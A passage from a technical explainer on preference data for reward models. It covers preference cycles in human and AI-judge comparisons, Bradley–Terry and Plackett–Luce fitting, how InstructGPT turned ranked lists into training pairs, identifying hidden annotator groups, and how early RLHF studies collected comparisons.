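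In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies. They argued that a person's preferences may be transitive at every moment even if their order changes over time. For example, someone who is equally likely to hold the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, ranked from best to worst, would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and would choose B over C and C over A just as often. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although the person never has a cyclic preference. Many of the datasets they examined were consistent with transitive preferences that change in this way.

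A person may waver between different orders of A, B and C, but any single order agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The rates at which the person makes these three choices therefore cannot add up to more than 200% if wavering is the only cause. Wavering could explain rates of 60% each, which total 180%, but not rates of 80% each, which total 240%. Rates of 80%, measured over enough answers, would be strong evidence of an intransitive preference.

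*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama language models against both standards, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of transitive orders. The mixture described most of the models better, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both standards.

Chawla and colleagues had seven models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes, with 50 items of each kind. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Random variation around a single ranking could not explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity, even when the wording and presentation order stayed the same. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better.

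Chawla and colleagues suggest that the models have absorbed conflicting values from millions of writers. That seems plausible for moral dilemmas but less so for city populations, which have a correct order. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about cities took the equivalent of almost five different orders. Adding orders makes the description more flexible, so the extra ones may sometimes capture errors rather than conflicting values.

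### Several people who are each consistent

Suppose three annotators rank the same three outputs from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each annotator's ranking is transitive, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

If three annotators ranked the outputs at random, their majority preferences among any three outputs would form a cycle one time in 18. Real annotators usually agree more than that, which makes cycles rarer, but a longer list contains more triples that could form one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no output beats every other by majority, there must be a cycle. A cycle can also occur among the outputs ranked below a clear winner, as in the example with five outputs.

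*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses three such annotators to show that average preferences can be impossible to represent with Bradley–Terry. The model can still be fitted, but it gives all three outputs equal scores. Each output wins two of its three judgements against one rival and one of three against the other, for a total of three wins in six. Equal scores predict the same total, so they fit best. The model then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the real rates are 67% in one direction and 33% in the other. The scores would be the same if people had chosen between the outputs at random.

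Using only one annotator's judgements would make them transitive again, but it would discard two-thirds of the data. Recording who made each judgement is more useful, because a developer can then analyse each annotator's answers separately. If a cycle disappears, that suggests it came from differences between annotators. If it remains within one person's answers, repeating the questions can show whether it was a slip.

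### What a ranked list can hide

Ranking A, B and C side by side rules out a cycle, which might improve the data. The annotator who cares about both writing and accuracy could see that A is far less accurate than C, decide how much that matters, and apply the same standard to B. The ranking would then be more carefully considered than three separate choices. But the annotator may have three preferences that form a cycle and drop one because the interface requires an order. Which one they drop could depend on the layout.

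An experiment could test whether ranking outputs side by side helps annotators resolve cyclic preferences or only hides the cycles. The same annotators would judge the same triples in both formats, weeks apart, half starting with pairs and half with lists. They would repeat the judgements often enough to separate stable cycles from occasional mistakes. Suppose an annotator's pairwise choices on a triple repeatedly form the same cycle. Ranking has helped to resolve the conflict if the annotator gives the same ranking in every layout and chooses consistently with it when shown the pairs again. It has only hidden the conflict if the ranking changes with the layout or the cycle returns when the annotator goes back to pairs.

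Some evidence from language models supports the more optimistic view. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge write down its criteria for a question once and use them for every pair of answers. The rate at which the judge changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped fell by 16.1%, and a broader measure of inconsistency fell by 11.0%. Some of the inconsistency therefore came from criteria that shifted between pairs. Seeing all the answers together might also keep a person's criteria steady.

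### Cycles in human judgements of model outputs

Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students compare six answers to each of 50 questions, covering all 15 pairs in both presentation orders, or 30 judgements per question. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version, they all came from one model. The researchers counted how many judgements would have to change to make them all consistent with a single ranking, with ties allowed. The average was 2.2 of the 30 in the easy version and 6.5 in the hard version.

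Most of this inconsistency comes from pairs that received conflicting verdicts in their two presentation orders, not from intransitivity. At least one verdict in each such pair has to change, even if there are no cycles. These conflicts occurred in 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, accounting for 2.2 and 5.0 changes per question, respectively. That leaves fewer than 0.1 changes per question for easy answers and about 1.5 for hard ones.

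Those 1.5 changes could come from slips, from pooling people with different tastes, or from individuals whose preferences really are cyclic. We can't tell which, because Feng and colleagues deliberately gave the two presentations of each pair to different people and combined everyone's judgements before looking for an order. To separate these explanations, one person would have to judge all the pairs for a question more than once.

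### Cycles in AI judgements

Thirteen AI judges compared hard answers in the same study. The same subtraction leaves between 0.2 and 0.9 changes per question, fewer than for the human group, although ten of the thirteen gave conflicting verdicts on the same pair more often than the people did. The number may be lower because each AI judge was a single judge, while the human judgements came from 20 people. However, a judge that often reverses its verdicts has fewer firm preferences that could form a cycle, so the subtraction may understate intransitivity.

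*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested for three-way cycles in AI judges' comparisons of long answers to the same question. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random errors alone could produce rates like these. For three outputs with evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores, a judge that picks the better of two neighbours 85% of the time would produce a cycle in just under 5% of triples. At 70% accuracy, the rate would be about 15%. Repeating the comparisons would show whether the same cycles reappear.

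Cycle rates also look much higher when researchers count whole sets of outputs instead of triples. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four AI judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. One judge's verdicts on fluency contained at least one cycle for 66.7% of the documents. But eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a 2% chance of a cycle in each would affect 68% of documents if the triples were independent. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents, and removing those documents barely changed the ranking of the summarising systems on coherence. The paper therefore considers cycles more useful for finding documents with unreliable judgements than for correcting a ranking.

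Better judging methods can reduce cycles. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports lowering violation rates in sets of five answers by 10.82 to 36.93 percentage points, so at least one judge's violation rate must have started above 36%.

A developer can also avoid cycles by having the judge score each answer separately, because numbers always have an order. But this consistency doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both approaches on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs where the preferred answer is known. They averaged the judge's possible verdicts, weighted by probability, and tried prompts with and without a request for an explanation. With the better prompt for each approach, GPT-4o was right 88.0% of the time when it scored answers separately and 90.5% when it chose between the two.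 The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2%.

### Fitted scores as a voting rule

When annotators disagree, fitting a single set of scores amounts to holding a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the voting rule is close to the Borda count. On each ballot, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, so its total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all the ballots.

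Bradley–Terry scores give the same order as Borda counts if every output has its own score, the developer knows the true win rate for every pair, and all pairs are weighted equally. At the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Against the same opponents, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the output with more wins must have the higher score. The orders match even if people don't choose as Bradley–Terry assumes or majority preferences form cycles.

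The scores therefore still measure how well each output does against the others on average, even when preferences are intransitive. Halpern and colleagues explain that averaging in this way favours outputs that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. Critics of the Borda count object that it can reward blandness.

A more serious problem is that near-duplicates can change the winner. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The developer then adds B′, which is B with a spelling mistake, and everyone prefers B to B′. A beats both B and B′ 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and B′ every time, so its average is 70%. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce several versions of one answer, so this could easily happen.

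Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours. It makes the scores insensitive to near-duplicates, but the scores then depend on how the developer chooses to measure similarity.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This can change which output wins, even though it looks like removing noise. It changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many opponents an output beats by majority. In the example where A beat B and C 60% of the time each, A has two majority wins and B has one, so A comes first, whereas B came first without the vote.

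A reward model can also break a more basic rule, that if every annotator prefers one output to another, the preferred one should get the higher score. The rule holds when each output has its own score, but a network has to use the same weights for all outputs. Suppose four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and every annotator ranks them 400, 300, 100, 200 from best to worst. A model whose only input was length would learn to score longer answers higher, because annotators preferred the longer answer in five of the six pairs. It would then score the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, even though every annotator preferred the shorter one.

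Real reward models use much more than length, but Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that the same failure can occur in linear models and in some richer ones. Changing the voting rule wouldn't remove every objection either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a few basic fairness conditions at once, as Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

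### Methods that allow cycles

One alternative is a general preference model, which takes two outputs together and predicts which one people will prefer, without needing to score each separately. Such a model can represent a cycle. If each output were a hand on a clock that beat any hand less than half a turn behind it, a hand at 4 o'clock would beat one at 12, one at 8 would beat the one at 4, and the one at 12 would beat the one at 8.

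However, no fourth hand could beat all three, because they are spread around the whole clock. A model needs extra dimensions to represent a clear winner above a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used existing data to construct this case, in which one answer beat three others and those three formed a cycle. A two-dimensional general preference model failed to learn the cycle. A hybrid that added a separate score learned it, and finished with higher accuracy than a four-dimensional general model. During training, accuracy first rose to about 75%, when the models had learned the three pairs that included the winner but were still at chance on the other three. It then rose towards 100%. The researchers built the cycles themselves, so the test shows only that the hybrid can learn cycles where they exist.

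Statisticians can also split the judgements into a part that scores explain and a cyclic part. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds this split into an extension of Bradley–Terry. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 88%, the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2 around the cycle. Subtracting a third of that total from each removes the cyclic part, and the amount subtracted measures how cyclic the judgements are. The remaining score differences are consistent, with A 0.27 below B and B 1.33 above C, so B ranks first.

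Even with a prediction for every pair, we still need a way to choose which output to produce. Nash learning from human feedback, named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, trains a language model to do as well as possible against its strongest competitor. In the cycle where each output wins two-thirds of the time against the next, a model that always gave A would lose two-thirds of the time to one that always gave C. But a model that gives each output a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. If one output wins a majority of comparisons against each of the others, the method without its usual restrictions always gives that output.

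Halpern and colleagues report that this approach has essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee for annotators' average satisfaction, if each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model and makes one comparison. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that preparing for the worst opponent may be too pessimistic a goal. They propose starting with any output and repeatedly moving to another, with a higher probability of moving to outputs that people prefer to the current one. The long-run frequency of each output determines how often the trained model should produce it. If preferences form a cycle, the process moves around it, so the result is again a mixture of outputs rather than a ranking.

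### When a single score is good enough

Lambert says that preferences can be intransitive when choices are complex, yet almost everyone still trains on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which gives each output a single score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) defends the loss as a smooth approximation to preferences that are only partly transitive. The paper's procedure corrected or gave less weight to judgements that created cycles and contradicted a trusted reward model. Together with other checks, this raised agreement on objective questions to 93%, compared with 81% for human annotation alone. But the trusted model also gives each output a single score, so the procedure would treat a real cycle as a mistake.

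*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* measured how much information is lost by giving each language model a single score, using 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, which was statistically significantly more than the 2.5% average in simulations where chance was the only source of cycles. However, after allowing for chance, the best set of scores lost only about 0.0013 bits per vote. A cycle in which each output beats the next two-thirds of the time would lose 0.082 bits, about sixty times as much. These votes compare models over many different prompts, so cycles among the answers to a single prompt could have cancelled out.

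Koriyama and Liang show mathematically that Nash learning, training on a single score, and their own method give nearly the same result when the cyclic part is small, so switching to a more complicated method would gain little. But a small loss in predicting votes can still have a large effect on the trained model. Halpern and colleagues warn that if training pushes hard towards high scores, even a slight error in the gap between two outputs' scores can greatly change how often the model produces each one.

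## Turning a side-by-side ranking into training pairs

The usual reward model loss compares two outputs at a time, so a developer who has collected ranked lists must convert them into pairs. The best-known example comes from InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI language models that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors ranked the outputs and why the first attempt to learn from the rankings failed.

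### What OpenAI collected for InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they ranked outputs as the researchers did. For each prompt, a contractor first rated the outputs one at a time from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it gave harmful advice. After judging every output individually, the contractor ranked all of them, between four and nine, on one screen. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

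Ouyang and colleagues used ranked lists to collect comparisons faster. They split each list into all its possible pairs, which gives six pairs for a list of four outputs and 36 for a list of nine. Their training set had 33,207 prompts, so it would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before they removed ties.

The researchers dropped the tied pairs. If a contractor sorted nine outputs into three tied groups of three, nine of the 36 pairs would be dropped. Whether this distorts the scores depends on why people choose ties. In Davidson's model, described earlier, the ratio of wins to losses doesn't depend on how common ties are, so dropping them doesn't distort the scores. In Rao and Kupper's model, people declare a tie when they can't see a clear difference, and dropping those ties makes the gaps between outputs look too large. With θ = 2, an output three times as strong as another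 would win 4.2 times for every loss instead of three.

Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 percentage points). If that figure covers only pairs without ties, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.45, almost the same as for the OpenAI researchers who compared summaries in 2020. A separate group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

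The researchers also tested whether reward models learned only the tastes of particular people. They split the contractors into five groups and trained each model on the preferences of four. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

The paper calls the same data rankings in its abstract and comparisons in its introduction. Its outline of the method reads "labelers indicate which output they prefer for a given input". Someone who read only the introduction could conclude that contractors saw two outputs at a time. Both words are defensible, because the contractors produced rankings and the reward model was trained on comparisons.

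### Why shuffling the pairs failed

At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it learned details of the training examples that didn't help it score new ones.

Shuffling the pairs led the reward model to overfit because pairs from the same list overlap. In a list of nine outputs, each output belongs to eight pairs, so one text can lead to eight separate updates of the network. In a list of K outputs, it can lead to K − 1. Repeating an output this way within one pass had the same effect as going through the data more than once, which also tended to make the model overfit.

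Suppose the best of nine answers opens with an unusual phrase. That answer is the chosen output in all eight of its pairs. After a few updates, the network could recognise the phrase and give the answer a high score, which would lower the loss on the remaining pairs without teaching the network anything useful about other prompts. This risk is lower when people judge pairs separately, because each output then typically appears in only one comparison.

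The solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together:

1. Run the network once on each of the K outputs to get K scores.
2. Use those scores to calculate the Bradley–Terry loss for every pair.
3. Average the losses, so that the whole list counts as one training example.
4. Update the network on a batch of 64 prompts, which could include up to 2,304 pairs.

With σ for the logistic function, the loss for one prompt is

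loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · Σ ln σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

where the sum covers all the pairs in the list.

The annotator in the first example ranks four outputs B, D, A, C. If the network starts by giving them equal scores, each output is expected to win 1.5 of its three comparisons, but B wins three, D two, A one and C none. The loss therefore pushes the scores by amounts proportional to +0.25 for B, +0.08 for D, −0.08 for A and −0.25 for C. Each output gets one push that combines all its wins and losses, instead of three pushes at different times.

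This also saves computation. A list of nine outputs requires only nine runs of the network, because all 36 pairs use the same nine scores. Training on the pairs separately would require scoring each output again for every pair it appears in. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model stopped overfitting and became much more accurate on new data.

People preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. That doesn't show that ranking several outputs together works better than comparing two at a time, because OpenAI didn't train a version on separately collected pairs, and the training also included answers that contractors had written.

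### Modelling the whole list at once

Grouping the pairs prevents repeated updates, but the loss still treats each pair as a separate judgement. The Plackett–Luce model instead assigns a probability to the whole ranking. It assumes that the annotator picks the best output first, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an output's chance of being picked next is its strength divided by the total strength of the remaining outputs, where strength is again e raised to the power of the score.

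Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, so their strengths are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The probability of the order A, B, C is

7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72/(2.72 + 1) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

The pairwise loss instead multiplies the probabilities of A over B, B over C and A over C:

0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471

Part of the difference is the 0.127 probability, calculated earlier, that three separate judgements form a cycle, which a list cannot contain. Excluding cycles and rescaling the other probabilities raises 0.471 to 0.540, which is now too high:

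| Order | Plackett–Luce | Product of three pairs | Product, excluding cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 | 0.540 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Either cycle | 0 | 0.127 | 0 |

The Plackett–Luce figures differ from the last column because pairs from one list are not independent. Fang and colleagues describe an equivalent form of the model in which, as in Thurstone's theory, each output makes an impression that varies randomly around its score, and the annotator sorts the outputs by these impressions. If C happens to make an unusually good impression, it is likely to beat both A and B, whereas in separate comparisons it would have to make such an impression each time.

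Treating pairs from a list as independent therefore underestimates how often a list is badly wrong. Under Plackett–Luce, C comes first 9.0% of the time, but the last column gives only 3.7%. An analyst who uses the product would treat one strange list as stronger evidence than it is.

Plackett–Luce makes two strong assumptions. The first is that annotators work from the best output down. If they eliminated the worst output first, by a similar rule, the probabilities of A, C, B and B, A, C would swap. The second, which Bradley–Terry shares, is that the odds of choosing one output over another don't depend on what else is in the list. This rule is known as Luce's choice axiom. Fang and colleagues mention the standard objection to it, the red bus–blue bus problem. Someone who is equally likely to travel by car or red bus would probably still take the car half the time if the bus company painted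 some buses blue, but the axiom implies that the car's share would fall to a third. Two nearly identical answers in one list could cause the same error.

### Which pairs to keep

Splitting a ranked list into pairs, which statisticians call rank-breaking, can give the right scores even if the pairs are not independent. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), Hossein Azari Soufiani and colleagues studied which ways of splitting are reliable. Khetan and Oh took the question further in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016).

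The same three outputs show what can go wrong. Suppose a developer has a huge number of lists that follow the Plackett–Luce model, keeps certain pairs from each list and counts how often each output wins. The odds of winning would be:

| Pairs kept from each list | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 2.7 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| All pairs | 2.7 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| The best output against each of the others | 2.7 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
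| Neighbours in the list only | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| The best output against the worst only | 6.1 | 3.3 | 20.1 |

Keeping only pairs of neighbours from each ranking makes A's lead over C look too small. In the most common order, A, B, C, B separates A from C, so the developer would discard the comparison of A with C from most of the lists in which A clearly beats C.

Keeping only the best and worst outputs has the opposite effect. A developer might do this to get clear contrasts, but it nearly triples A's apparent odds against C. A reward model trained on such pairs could still rank the outputs correctly, but its scores would exaggerate the gaps between them.

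The methods that work keep every pair between the output picked at a given step and the outputs still left, while those that fail keep only some of these pairs, chosen based on how the annotator ranked the rest. InstructGPT's method keeps all pairs, which satisfies the rule at every step, so it would recover the right scores if its contractors' rankings followed the Plackett–Luce model.

The rule also covers best-of-K choices, where the annotator stops after picking the best output. Plackett–Luce gives A a 66.5% chance of being the best of the three outputs, and a developer can train on that probability directly. Splitting the choice into A over B and A over C also leads to the right odds, as the table shows. But the developer must not add a pair between B and C, because the annotator never compared them.

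All the pairs in a ranked list can be used, but they need not count equally. The first pick from nine outputs produces eight pairs and the last, between the two remaining outputs, produces one, yet each is a single decision. Khetan and Oh's central idea is to weight pairs differently, which improves accuracy while keeping the convenience of working with pairs.

### How much a list is worth

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare InstructGPT's method with fitting Plackett–Luce to whole lists. They assume that people rank outputs as Plackett–Luce predicts and that an output's score is a weighted sum of known features. The second assumption is like training only the last layer of a network.

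They prove that both methods approach the true weights as the number of lists grows. With large samples, fitting whole lists is more efficient, meaning its estimates vary less from sample to sample. With small samples, their guarantee for whole lists is weaker and gets worse as lists get longer, but they think this comes from a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage.

Their result doesn't say how large the gain is in practice. It is easy to work out, though, in the simple case where every output has its own score and all the outputs are equally good. The table shows how many separately judged pairs, spread evenly over the same outputs, would pin down the scores equally well:

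| | 3 outputs | 4 outputs | 9 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the list | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| Value of the list, fitted whole | 2.3 | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Value of the list, split into all pairs | 2.3 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Value of a best-of-K choice | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

By this measure, the 36 pairs from a list of nine are equivalent to about 11 independent pairs. A developer who counted them as 36 would report margins of error that should be 1.8 times as wide. Fitting the whole list at once is slightly more accurate than splitting it into pairs. To match that accuracy, a developer who splits lists would need about 14% more lists of nine, or about 6% more lists of four. The gap between a full ranking and a best-of-K choice is much larger. For nine outputs, a best-of-K choice is equivalent to less than two independent pairs.

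InstructGPT's loss gives every prompt the same weight, although by these figures a list of nine provides about three times as much evidence about its outputs as a list of four. Equal weights may still be sensible, because people probably rank long lists less carefully. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options at a time, and InstructGPT's longest lists exceed that limit.

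Careless ranking could affect whole-list fitting more than splitting the ranking into pairs. Suppose again that a network starts with equal scores and the annotator ranks the outputs B, D, A, C. Plackett–Luce pushes their scores, in that order, by amounts proportional to +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so the last-place output, C, gets the largest push. With all pairs, the pushes on first and last place are equal in size. If annotators rank the best outputs carefully and rush the rest, a developer could use Plackett–Luce for only the first few places and leave the others unordered.

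Zhu and colleagues also describe a problem that neither way of fitting solves. An output that annotators have rarely compared can get a high score by luck. They construct a case with four possible outputs in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score gives a poor result on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. They propose a pessimistic approach that marks down outputs the data cover poorly.

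### Finding hidden groups of annotators

So far we have assumed that one set of scores describes everyone. If annotators fall into groups with different tastes, ranked lists can provide information that anonymous pairwise choices cannot.

Suppose half of all people prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, equally strongly, and each person compares one pair of answers. The shorter answer wins half the time, whatever the two lengths are. The result would be the same if nobody cared about length and everyone chose at random, and collecting millions more comparisons wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

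Suppose each person now sees a short, a medium and a long answer and picks the best. Half of them score the answers 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Under Plackett–Luce, 44% of people choose the short answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. If everyone chose at random, each answer would get 33%. The medium answer gets less than that because it is nobody's favourite, and its low share reveals that there are two groups.

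*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses opposite tastes like these to prove that one pairwise choice per person cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a population. It then applies a theorem from economics showing that a single best-of-three choice per person can be enough, without a full ranking.

The theorem requires each person's score for an output to be a weighted sum of known features, such as length and accuracy, with weights that differ between people. The outputs must vary enough in all of these features, and the developer must not show different kinds of output to different kinds of people. People must choose as Plackett–Luce predicts, extreme tastes must be rare enough, and the number of people must be unlimited.

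The first condition matters in the example because a single group that disliked medium-length answers could also produce shares of 44%, 12% and 44%. The theorem rules this out because, if length is the only feature and its weight is fixed, the medium answer can never be a person's least favourite.

Chidambaram and colleagues also show an exception to the proof that pairs fail. Pairwise choices do reveal someone's preferences if that person judges enough different pairs. The number of pairs has to grow with the number of features, so they consider this impractical for realistic reward models. Still, the exception means that the problem is having few answers per person as well as using pairs. Raheja and Pochhi repeat the result in their survey without this exception, describe rankings of three or more as necessary, and credit the result to the wrong researchers.

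Three outputs are not always enough, either. Suppose there are two equal groups, and one ranks four answers A, B, C, D while the other ranks them B, A, D, C. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rankings of any three of these answers would look the same if the groups' orders were instead A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of three answers show that people disagree about A and B and about C and D, but only rankings of all four show which of these opinions are held by the same people.

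More generally, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that rankings of fewer than 2k items cannot always identify k groups. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four items, and three groups need at least six. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves similar limits for incomplete rankings, including best-of-K choices.

The limit on list length is consistent with the theorem about best-of-three choices because they rest on different assumptions. The limit applies when every group can have any score for every item, so nothing learned from one set of items carries over to another. The theorem assumes that the same few features explain everyone's choices, so a developer can combine evidence from many different sets of outputs. It is unclear which assumption is closer to the truth for language models. Many features matter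 to people, and nobody has a complete list.

A developer may not need lists if the records show who made each judgement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* gives three possible explanations for an even split on a single pair: people have lasting differences in taste, their answers vary at random, or they would have chosen a tie if the interface had allowed it. A developer can't tell these apart from anonymous choices, but asking the same people again shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. Everyone's second answer will match their first if half the annotators always prefer A and half always prefer B, whereas only about half the answers will match if everyone chooses at random.

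### Do lists train better models?

Developers can also use DPO to train language models on ranked lists without a separate reward model. DPO implicitly scores each output by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. To train on whole lists or best-of-K choices, developers put these scores into the Plackett–Luce formula instead of the Bradley–Terry one.

Chidambaram and colleagues used this approach to train several models at once, one for each hidden group. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates which group each person probably belongs to and retrains the models accordingly. They tested it on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person chose once, from either two or three phrases.

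| How the models learned | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (its opposite) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, choosing from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Groups, choosing from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models with the true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The percentages show how often the best available model predicted each personality's preferences. Three options helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but not with the third, where a single model for everyone did better than either version that had to find the groups. Even with three options, accuracy was far lower than when the researchers knew who belonged to which group. A choice from three options also carries more information than a choice from two, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

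Li and colleagues fit groups to longer lists. Since real lists are often too short to identify the groups, they add answers generated by the base model, before any training on preferences, and assume that these are worse than all the answers already ranked. They report that their method sorted rankings into groups 43.7% more accurately on average, and predicted rankings 15.2% more accurately, than a single Plackett–Luce model or groups fitted to pairs. Tripling the length of the lists gave a gain of 4.6% over training on the original short lists.

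The assumption about the extra answers mostly holds: when the researchers scored them with a trained model, 81% came below the existing answers. The proof that longer lists identify the groups relies on how often each answer, including the extra ones, would reach the top places. But the method always puts the extra answers at the bottom, so its data contain no such information. The reported gains may therefore have more to do with how the lists guide training than with the proof.

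Neither experiment isolates the benefit of treating a list as a whole, because each also changes the number of groups or the amount of information in each judgement. LiRE, the robot-training method described earlier, doesn't isolate it either, because it split its complete lists into pairs for training. Its advantage over independent pairs therefore came from how it collected the judgements, not from a list-based loss.

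A cleaner test would train two reward models on the same human rankings, one with InstructGPT's averaged pairs and the other with Plackett–Luce. The calculation for equally good outputs suggests that the difference would be modest for short lists if annotators behave as Plackett–Luce predicts. If they don't, either method could produce the better model. Raheja and Pochhi describe training on lists as underexplored. Most developers who collect rankings have little reason to stop using pairs until someone shows that training on whole lists produces a better model from the same amount of annotation.

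## What published training procedures did

The word "ranking" in a training report can describe a choice between two outputs, and "comparisons" can come from ranked lists of nine, as they did for InstructGPT. Five questions help a reader find out what happened:

1. How many outputs did each annotator see at once, and where did the outputs come from?
2. What did the interface record: a winner, a full order or a degree of preference?
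3. What did the developers do with ties and weak preferences, and did they discard any judgements?
4. How much of the recorded information did the training loss use?
5. Did anyone compute a ranking of the outputs before training the reward model?

Developers often record more detailed preferences than they use in training, so a reward model may not have learned seven degrees of preference even if annotators used a seven-point scale. The term "ranking" can also be misleading. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models with downloadable weights, calls its formula for learning from two outputs a "binary ranking loss", although its annotators compared only two outputs at a time.

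### Pairs of outputs

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two short video clips. The contractors could choose one, call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them. Answers took three to five seconds on average, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The two clips generally started from different situations, which made the answers harder to interpret than a choice between two replies to the same prompt.

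The researchers trained several reward models on different random samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this method crude, and it made the results worse in some tasks. Each reward model learned directly from the pairs, and the researchers never ranked the clips.

Stiennon and colleagues also used pairs, asking labellers to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. Labellers first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The loss used only which summary won, so choices made with low confidence counted as much as those made with high confidence.

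The researchers used only each labeller's more confident answers to select the best reward model. They set the threshold for each labeller by estimating how confident an answer had to be to agree with the researchers' own judgement 80% of the time. They also tried removing less confident answers from the training data, but this made the reward models less accurate.

The researchers usually collected only one judgement per pair so that they could get as many pairs judged as possible. When three labellers judged the same pair, their most common answer matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller's answer.

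*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic chatbot. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In conversations meant to test helpfulness, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. In conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one, so developers have to reverse those choices before using them to teach harmlessness. These conversations became more harmful as they went on, which the researchers believed made it difficult to train a model to be both helpful and harmless.

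Anthropic's interface recorded the strength of each preference. The researchers discarded preferences at the weakest level and weighted the rest equally, which left no ties in the data.

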